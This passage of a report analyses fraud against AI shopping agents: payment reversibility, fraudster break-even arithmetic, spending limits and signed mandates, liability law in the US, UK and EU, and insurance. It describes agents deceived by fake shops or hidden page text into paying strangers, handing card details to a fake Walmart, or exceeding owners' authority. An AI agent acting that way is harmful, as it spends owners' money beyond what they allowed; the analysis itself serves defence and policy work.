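In the earlier examples, the fraudster kept $40 from each success after cash-out. Whether that is realistic depends on how the agent pays, because payment methods differ in how easily a payment can be reversed and in what the fraudster needs in order to receive it.

### Four ways to collect

| Method | Who can reverse it | Speed | Limit on the amount | What the fraudster needs |
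|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The owner, by disputing the charge | Approval in seconds, payout to the shop in days | The card's limit | A merchant account |
| Bank transfer | The bank, if it acts before the money moves on | Seconds in the UK, sometimes days elsewhere | The bank's limit | A bank account, often a mule's |
| Stablecoin | No bank, though some issuers can freeze coins | Seconds or minutes | The balance in the wallet | A wallet and a way to exchange coins for cash |
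| Refund from a business | The business, by pursuing the customer | Usually days | Usually the price paid | An ordinary customer account |

Stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, remove most of the protection that the sceptics rely on. Suppose an agent pays a fake shop $50 by card, processing costs the fraudster $6.60 (at the rate RX-Promotion paid), and owners dispute 60% of such payments before he can withdraw the money. He keeps an average of $13.40. If the agent pays in stablecoins instead, and exchanging and laundering them costs 5%, he keeps $47.50. If one agent in five pays, reaching each agent costs 10 cents and finding the deception costs $5,000, he breaks even after reaching 1,938 agents when they pay by card and 532 when they pay in stablecoins. He can also open as many wallets as he likes, whereas banks limit merchant accounts.

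For now, agents probably make most of their purchases by card. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for American retail banks, reports that card networks handle the vast majority of consumer payments. It also warns that agents looking for lower prices may send payments through newer systems with fewer protections. A fake shop could exploit this by offering a discount for paying in stablecoins, which an agent told to find the cheapest offer might accept. The difficulty of cashing out therefore remains a strong limit on fraud only if the agent, or whoever sets it up, insists on a reversible payment method when the seller is unfamiliar.

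Bank transfers lie between the two. The UK has had almost instant transfers since 2008, but according to the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), payment firms may now delay a transfer by up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer. Contacting the customer could work better when the victim is an agent, because the agent's owner has never heard the fraudster's story, while a person who has fallen for a scam may insist that the payment is genuine.

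### Refunds that need no accomplice

Refunds are the easiest money to collect because the business sends them to someone it already considers a customer. A dishonest customer who persuades a company's AI agent to refund him needs no merchant account, money mule or wallet. The money arrives on his own card, and his bank sees a routine credit from a real shop.

A dishonest shopper's gain is limited. If he wants a $100 pair of shoes and gets a refund while keeping them, he is $100 better off, and if the attempt fails, he has lost only a few minutes. A professional who has to resell the shoes for $60 loses $40 on each pair unless he gets the refund, so more than 40% of his claims must succeed for him to make a profit. In Zhang's tests, no more than 26.5% of such attempts succeeded against any model. Refund fraud therefore suits dishonest shoppers better than professionals, provided that the business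 never refunds more than the customer paid.

### Five dollars from 100,000 agents

A fraudster can take $500,000 by taking $5 from each of 100,000 agents or $5,000 from each of 100 people. Suppose one in 100 agent owners notices the $5 charge and complains, while 86 of the 100 people complain about losing $5,000, and the bank recovers the money from the fraudster after every complaint. As in earlier examples, one in five agents contacted pays, and each contact costs 10 cents, while one in 100 people contacted pays, and each contact costs $20 in labour.

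| | $5 from each of 100,000 agents | $5,000 from each of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,000 | 86 |
| Money the bank recovers | $5,000 | $430,000 |
| Cost of reaching victims | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| What the fraudster has left | $445,000 | a loss of $130,000 |

The complaint rates are invented, and the table leaves out payment processing, which would cost more for many small payments. But the table shows why reversibility matters far more for large thefts. If nobody could reverse the payments, the fraudster would make $450,000 from the agents, hardly more than before, but he would make a profit of $300,000 from the people instead of a loss. This may be one reason why scams that take large sums from people often use cryptocurrency.

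The small thefts produce more complaints in total, but each complaint is less likely to lead to an investigation. Someone who loses $5,000 will press for one, but police have little reason to open a case over $5, and a bank may find it cheaper to refund the money than to investigate. An owner may also fail to recognise the $5 charge as fraud, because her agent chose the seller and she has never heard of it.

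A payment network can see more of what is happening than any one victim can. If all the money goes to one shop, customers dispute 1% of the payments in the first fraud and 86% in the second, so a network that looked only at disputes might miss the small thefts in the first. It could instead look at whether the customers are people or agents. Visa says it is giving purchases by agents their own transaction identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. When agents place one order in 6,150, an honest shop with 100,000 agent customers should have about 615 million human ones. A new shop whose customers are nearly all agents would stand out long before 1,000 people complained.

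Spreading the payments over 100 shops would leave each with only about ten complaints, but each shop's mix of customers would still be suspicious. Once somebody had identified the shops, the agents' provider could warn every owner whose agent had paid them, including the 99% who hadn't complained.

### How controls change the gain per success

Let A be the amount the fraudster asks for and L the most that the agent may spend. Let q be the share of payments that the owner approves, and k the share of the money that the fraudster keeps after disputes and fees. With s as the success rate and c as the cost of reaching an agent, his average gain per agent is

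s · q · k · min(A, L) − c

Suppose that he asks for $200, deceives one agent in five and keeps half of the money.

| Controls | Average gain per agent | Agents needed to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $19.90 | 252 |
| Owner approves three payments in ten | $5.90 | 848 |
| $50 limit | $4.90 | 1,021 |
| $50 limit, and owner approves three in ten | $1.40 | 3,572 |

A payment limit and owner confirmation multiply each other's effect, and neither requires the agent to recognise fraud. But a $50 limit doesn't stop a $5 theft, and a shop can charge repeatedly under a per-payment limit unless there is also a monthly budget. Confirmation works only if the owner looks at what she approves, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows. Many people seem to want it anyway. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reports that only one consumer in ten is willing to let an agent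 complete a purchase alone.

A purchase mandate is a digitally signed record of what the owner allowed. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an overview by the law firm Fenwick, says that one of the problems new payment protocols have to solve is proving that a user authorised a particular payment. In the Agent Payments Protocol, as Google announced it in September 2025, an owner who is present signs the exact basket and price. If she will be away, she signs conditions in advance, and the agent buys when it finds something that meets them.

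A signed basket stops a shop from raising the price or adding a fee afterwards. Signed conditions protect the owner less. The fake ALDI shop would satisfy a mandate for a television on wheels at under $150, because the mandate specifies the product and price but not the seller. The owner could name the shops she trusts, but then the agent couldn't look for bargains elsewhere.

Visa's scheme mainly concerns the agent's identity. The company vets agents' providers and issues card tokens, which stand in for the card number and are tied to one agent with the owner's consent. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes fake shops that are built to deceive agents and that harvest the card details after the first purchase to make more purchases. A token tied to one agent should make those details useless to the shop, though it doesn't recover the first payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets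 a shop check that an agent is genuine, but the owner of a deceived agent needed a check that the shop was genuine. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) lists merchant validation and new liability models among the parts of the payment system that still need adapting.

Mastercard's Agent Pay also relies on limits set in advance. *The Agentic Shift*, a newsletter from Trusted Agents, describes a pilot in which Santander processed a live payment by an agent that bought a T-shirt within predefined limits and permissions. The pilot showed that such a payment can go through a regulated bank, but not that the controls stop fraud.

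### Did the owner authorise the payment?

Payment law in all three jurisdictions separates payments the customer authorised from those she didn't, and generally protects her better against unauthorised ones. An agent's payment to a fraudster can be hard to classify. If the owner asks for a television and the agent buys one from a fake shop, the agent has done roughly what she asked. If hidden text on a page leads it to pay a stranger for nothing, it has gone beyond her request, but it used access she gave it.

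In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody else initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gives her card or login to someone who then exceeds the authority she gave, the official commentary makes her "fully liable" for that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The commentary gives relatives and co-workers as examples.

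The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court might treat the agent as a tool, in which case the owner arguably made the payment herself. Or it might decide that she gave her card to the company that runs the agent, so the exception would apply. She would probably lose either way. Her case would be stronger if the fraudster got her card details from the agent and made another payment himself, because the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when the person making it obtained the card from the consumer by fraud. Even then, the bank could object that he got the details from her agent, not from her.

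How much the owner loses depends heavily on whether the payment counts as authorised. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, an owner who loses $2,000 from her bank account through an unauthorised transfer bears at most $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days. If the payment counts as authorised, she can lose the whole $2,000. The bank has to prove that she authorised it, and a signed mandate could supply that proof. The mandate that protects her from an inflated price could therefore prevent her from getting a refund when the agent pays a fake shop within its terms.

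Credit card users are better protected. Regulation Z limits their liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but it treats a charge as authorised if the person making it had even "apparent authority", which may cover an agent that exceeded its instructions. Mondaq's *Authorizing agentic payments* points out that the law also lets cardholders dispute goods that didn't arrive as agreed. A cardholder can therefore dispute a charge from a fake shop without settling who authorised it. Visa's promise of zero liability also covers only unauthorised charges, so the same uncertainty applies. In November 2026, Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents.

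In the United Kingdom, payment firms generally bear the cost of unauthorised payments. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the example of someone who lets an agent spend £100 a month. She hasn't authorised each purchase individually, so it is unclear which purchases count as unauthorised. In July 2026, the government acknowledged that its payment regulations predate AI, and asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents.

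British banks must also reimburse many victims who authorised a transfer because a fraudster tricked them. *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost to scams covered by the rule in its first ten months, from October 2024. It is unclear whether the rule covers payments made by a deceived agent. *No Half Measures*, a report on this kind of fraud, defines it as tricking individuals or businesses into sending money, but here the fraudster tricked the agent rather than its owner. If a bank argued that the owner had authorised the payment by setting up the agent, and also that no person had been deceived, she could lose both the protection for unauthorised payments and the protection for scam victims. A regulator would have good reason to reject this combination of arguments, since the fraudster and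 the loss are the same as if she had been tricked into making the payment herself.

The FCA published the Mills Review of AI in consumer finance on July 6, 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it proposes that consumers should be able to give agents limited, verifiable and revocable authority. This would make it easier to tell when an agent had exceeded its authority, but it wouldn't settle who pays when an agent stays within its authority and still buys from a fraudster.

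Under current European Union rules, someone who authorises a transfer to a fraudster mostly bears the loss. Negotiators agreed on replacement rules in November 2025. According to Binar, a weak source on this point, these keep that default but add exceptions for when the fraudster impersonates the customer's bank and when the loss results from the bank's failure to apply required controls. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026), written after a European Parliament committee voted on the text on May 5, 2026, gives a similar account and adds that platforms that facilitate fraud may also be liable. The new rules apply 21 months after they enter into force, so owners can't rely on them before 2028.

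The first exception would do little for an owner whose agent paid a fake shop, since the shop didn't pretend to be her bank. Whether the second helps her depends on what the bank missed. Banks will have to check that the recipient's name matches the account, but a fake shop with an account in its own name passes that check. The new rules also don't clearly settle whether she authorised the payment. In June 2026 the law firm Osborne Clarke expected disputes to depend increasingly on whether a user had agreed to the specific recipient, amount and timing, and whether anyone could prove it.

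| Payment by a deceived agent | If it counts as unauthorised | If it counts as authorised |
|---|---|---|
| US bank transfer | The bank pays all but $50, if the owner reports it promptly | The owner pays |
| US credit card | The card issuer pays all but $50 at most | The owner pays, but can dispute goods that never arrived |
| UK bank transfer | The bank pays | Banks pay if the reimbursement rule covers deceived agents |
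| EU bank transfer, present rules | The bank pays | The owner usually pays |

Stablecoin users have weaker or less certain rights. Stablecoins are not yet regulated for payments in the UK, according to the government's consultation, and it is unclear how far Regulation E covers cryptocurrency in the US. In the EU, the banking regulator told national authorities to insist on strong authentication for stablecoin transfers, so customers must prove their identity in more than one way (EBA, 2025). This makes it harder for a thief to empty a wallet, but it doesn't protect an owner who approves a payment to a fake shop.

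### What the six banks want

On September 22, 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank jointly warned that shopping-agent technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections (The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). They singled out agents that ask for card details and type them directly into websites, as Comet did at Guardio's fake Walmart, and agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. They also said customers didn't know whether they would be protected or whom to turn to if something went wrong.

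Both risks are real, but the banks have a financial interest in how they are addressed. They may have to refund fraud on the accounts they provide, and they would lose card fees if agents moved to stablecoins. Their proposals include disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction and more transparency about how agents make decisions. Disclosure would help banks detect fraud and argue that the agent's owner or provider should pay for it.

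Others in the industry are just as divided. In a survey by the security firm Darwinium, cited in Digital Transactions (2026), 39% of fraud and risk leaders thought the AI provider should be responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. These respondents have an interest in having someone else bear the loss.

### Who pays decides who prevents

Suppose a fake shop would deceive 20,000 agents and cost their owners $800,000. The agents' provider could prevent 90% of the loss, or $720,000, by spending $100,000 on checks of unfamiliar sellers. The checks are worthwhile overall, but the provider comes out ahead only if it bears more than about 14% of the losses. The checks would save it $72,000 if it bore a tenth of the losses and $144,000 if it bore a fifth.

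Without a rule, the provider may bear almost none of the loss. People at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many owners would sue over small losses, because going to court is expensive and most online services' terms block class actions. Some providers will pay for the checks anyway to protect their reputation, particularly if customers can easily switch.

Owners can't repair a model, but they can set limits and read what they approve. A full refund for every mistake would give them less reason to do so. When it began, Britain's reimbursement rule addressed this problem by letting banks deduct up to £100 from a claim. With that deduction, the owner of an agent that loses £40 to fraud may get nothing back. Owners would then bear the losses from many small thefts, although they are the least able to notice a pattern.

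Banks can delay payments and close fraudsters' accounts. The British rule splits the cost of reimbursement equally between the bank that sent the money and the one that received it. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for money mules among its own customers. If the sending bank paid everything, the receiving bank would lose little by leaving those accounts open.

An owner may dispute a purchase that her agent got wrong, so honest merchants can lose money over mistakes they had no part in. If this happens often, they have a reason to turn agents away. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers. Most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

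American Express has voluntarily taken on some of this cost. According to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, a secondary source, the company launched a developer kit for shopping agents in 2026 and promised to cover erroneous purchases. The kit is meant to create a "controlled environment" for agents' transactions, which makes economic sense because a company that pays for agents' mistakes has a reason to control how they buy.

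### Insuring against a shared weakness

Card networks' refund promises already work much like insurance, which merchants fund through their fees. A separate policy could cover losses on bank transfers or stablecoins, but such losses are hard to pool because agents share weaknesses, so one deception can hit many owners at once. In the earlier example of a million agents, a deception has a 1% chance of costing every owner $40. If fraudsters launched one a year, the average annual loss would be 40 cents per owner. An insurer that charged each owner 60 cents a year would collect $600,000 annually but owe $40 million after a single success, almost 67 years of premiums.

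The insurer could cap its payout at $5 million per event, but then each owner would get back only $5 of her $40. It could also spread its policies over five models, with 200,000 agents on each. That would cut the largest loss from one deception to $8 million if no deception worked on more than one model. But the attacks that beat the most robust models in public competitions often worked on the others too, so an insurer couldn't rely on this. A spending limit is more dependable, because if no agent could lose more than $10, the worst case would be $10 million even if every model failed.
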